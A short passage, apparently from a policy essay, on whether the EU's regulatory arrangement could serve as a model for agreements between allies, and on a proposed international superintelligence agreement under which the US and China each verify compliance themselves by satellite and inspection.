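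The EU's arrangement would therefore be a good model for an agreement between allies. The EU, the United Kingdom and Japan could give one another's regulators similar rights with fairly modest changes, since they already share confidential information in other fields and trust one another's courts. Between the United States and China, it could at most be a model for the laws under which each government inspects its own companies. Neither would accept the other's word that those inspections were honest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would therefore have each country run its own verification effort, using satellites and other remote means as well as inspections.
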